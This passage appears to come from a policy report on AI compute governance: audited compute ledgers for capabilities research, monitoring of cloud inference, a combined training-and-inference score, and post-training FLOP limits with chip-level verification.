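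Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, and an outside auditor would verify them. The table applies the shares in Dean and Larsen's example to a company with 500,000 H100s, which provide 168 million GPU-hours in two weeks.

| Use | Share | GPU-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 32 million |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 3 million |
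| Checking for misuse | 4% | 7 million |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 108 million |
| Other research | 4% | 7 million |
| Idle | 7% | 12 million |

Together, capabilities research and the customer output used in training take 66% of GPU-hours, or about 111 million. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^26 operations every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

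The published report would also include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects the company had classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest first including the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. The figures would later move to financial reports or be covered by a dedicated regulation, where false statements would carry more serious penalties.

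Dean and Larsen say the basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. Dean and Larsen think further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error for the company in the table is about 10 million GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^25 operations, every two weeks. That much error is acceptable for checking whether research has fallen from 66% to 20%, but it could hide a training run above the EU's threshold.

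A legislature could also use the ledger to decide which companies a law covers. For example, the law could apply to any company that used more than 70 million H100-hours on capabilities research in three months. Like a trigger based on research spending, this one would include continual training and failed experiments, but it wouldn't change with rental prices or depend on how long a company expected its chips to last.

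Renting makes the ledger easier to check, because the hours in all the categories should add up to the hours on the cloud providers' bills. A company couldn't simply leave out a large job, but it could put the job in the wrong category. To catch that, an auditor would need the logs and would often have to ask what the work was for.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a classification under which cutting compute for capabilities research slows progress, even if companies rename or rearrange their work, and reasonable experts mostly agree on where an activity belongs. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet these conditions, but they reject this option because they want companies to have room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models. When in doubt, they would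 count an activity as capabilities research, and they would ignore uses that take very little compute.

Lifland, Dean, Larsen and colleagues suggest a simpler way to identify safety research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from hiding capabilities research in work that its competitors could read. These minimums would leave 5% of compute for everything else, which is less than a 6% error in the ledger.

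By California's standards, a ledger isn't simple, but outsiders can easily verify it if the law gives an auditor access. A company could predict its research compute from its budget, though it might not know how an auditor would classify every project. Small developers would need an exemption, perhaps based on their total compute, so they wouldn't have to keep detailed records just to prove that the law didn't apply to them.

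### Monitoring inference in the cloud

Some proposals would place duties on the companies that run models instead of changing which developers a training threshold covers. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 have technical building blocks in commercial use at a major provider. These building blocks are not finished safeguards, and Ansari assesses their reliability separately.

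Ansari assigned all the ratings, using evidence from four vendors. A second person independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few to say much about the ratings of the other 13.

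The ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates and that users have only low or medium technical ability. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a government running its own models. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, although a cloud company can still enforce limits outside the model. These measures don't help much when people run open models on their own computers.

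Goemans and colleagues describe three ways cloud providers could watch for dangerous inference: checking who their customers are, scanning some of the content for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. Some have objected that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. The US export rule of November 2026 now requires some of these checks, but only to find large customers from restricted countries.

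Scanning content is easiest when the cloud company also runs the model. An automated system could save records only when it was fairly sure it had found something like work on a pathogen. A customer who rents bare chips and runs a private model would be much harder to monitor without new technology for checking encrypted work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that large-scale monitoring would be legal or commercially workable even then.

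Looking for unusual computing has a different weakness, because an attacker's use may look ordinary. In the earlier example, 1,000 very long hacking tasks took 4 × 10^23 operations, or about 280,000 H100 GPU-hours. An attacker could run them in a month on about 390 chips, roughly half the computing that the export rule allows without a licence. A legitimate software company could easily place the same order.

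Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. A provider might investigate only when a content scan found something suspicious while the customer's compute use jumped, unless the work fitted a verified customer's known business. They add that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is feasible. Checking individual requests also raises more serious privacy problems than checking training runs, because it can reveal what people ask a model.

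These duties would fall on cloud companies when something happens during use, so a developer couldn't use them to determine before training whether its model will need extra safeguards. They could cover misuse of a model below every training threshold, as long as it ran on a monitored cloud.

### One score for training and inference

A law could try to combine both kinds of compute in one score. Adding the operations directly would achieve nothing, because a single task is tiny next to a training run. Adding logarithms avoids this problem:

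score = log₁₀(training compute) + w × log₁₀(inference multiple)

The inference multiple is how many times more compute the model uses on a task than for an ordinary answer, and w is the weight given to inference. The idea has some theoretical support. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern that researchers had already seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds about the same amount of accuracy, at least until the model reaches its plateau.

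The estimates of how much inference replaces training imply a weight from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations uses 100 times the ordinary amount of inference. With a weight of 0.5, its score is 26, the same as a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses the ordinary amount. With a weight of 1, its score is 27, a difference equivalent to a tenfold change in training compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory suggests that the best way to use inference varies with the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model.

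The law would also need to specify the inference multiple, because a developer can't know in advance what multiple each customer will choose. If the multiple were the same for every model, every score would rise by the same amount. With a multiple of 100 and a weight of 0.7, for example, a limit of 26 would be identical to a training compute threshold of about 4 × 10^24, which lawmakers could write directly. Testing models with a large token budget would be more useful, because it would measure how much each one gains from inference.

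### A separate limit for post-training

Another option is to count post-training compute separately, so that a huge pretraining run doesn't hide it. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in its proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence led by the United States and China.

That limit is very low by current standards. It equals about 70,000 H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or 100 chips running for a month, which would cost about $140,000. xAI used about a thousand times as much compute to post-train Grok 4. The developer in the earlier example, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month on updates, would reach the limit in a day.

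Even so, it would miss some useful training. A developer could carry out about 200 training steps as large as the late one that improved Tülu 405B before reaching the limit. Besides limiting compute, the agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

Checking such a low limit would require close control over chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still supervise known facilities if the thresholds fell, because they would monitor each chip individually. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun declared jobs and shut the facility down if necessary.

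Finding hidden chips would become impractical as thresholds fell. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A facility of that size could perform 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours. They also cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The owners of the other 4.5 million are less certain.

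A national law could use a higher post-training threshold to trigger notification instead of a ban. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would easily cover Grok 4, and the company making monthly updates would cross it in the fourth month. Developers could work out in advance whether they would cross it, and counting every update since pretraining would make clear when continual training became large enough to matter. But the law would need a firm definition of where pretraining ends. Otherwise a company could have a model write solutions to difficult problems, add them to the pretraining data for its next model and report almost no post-training.
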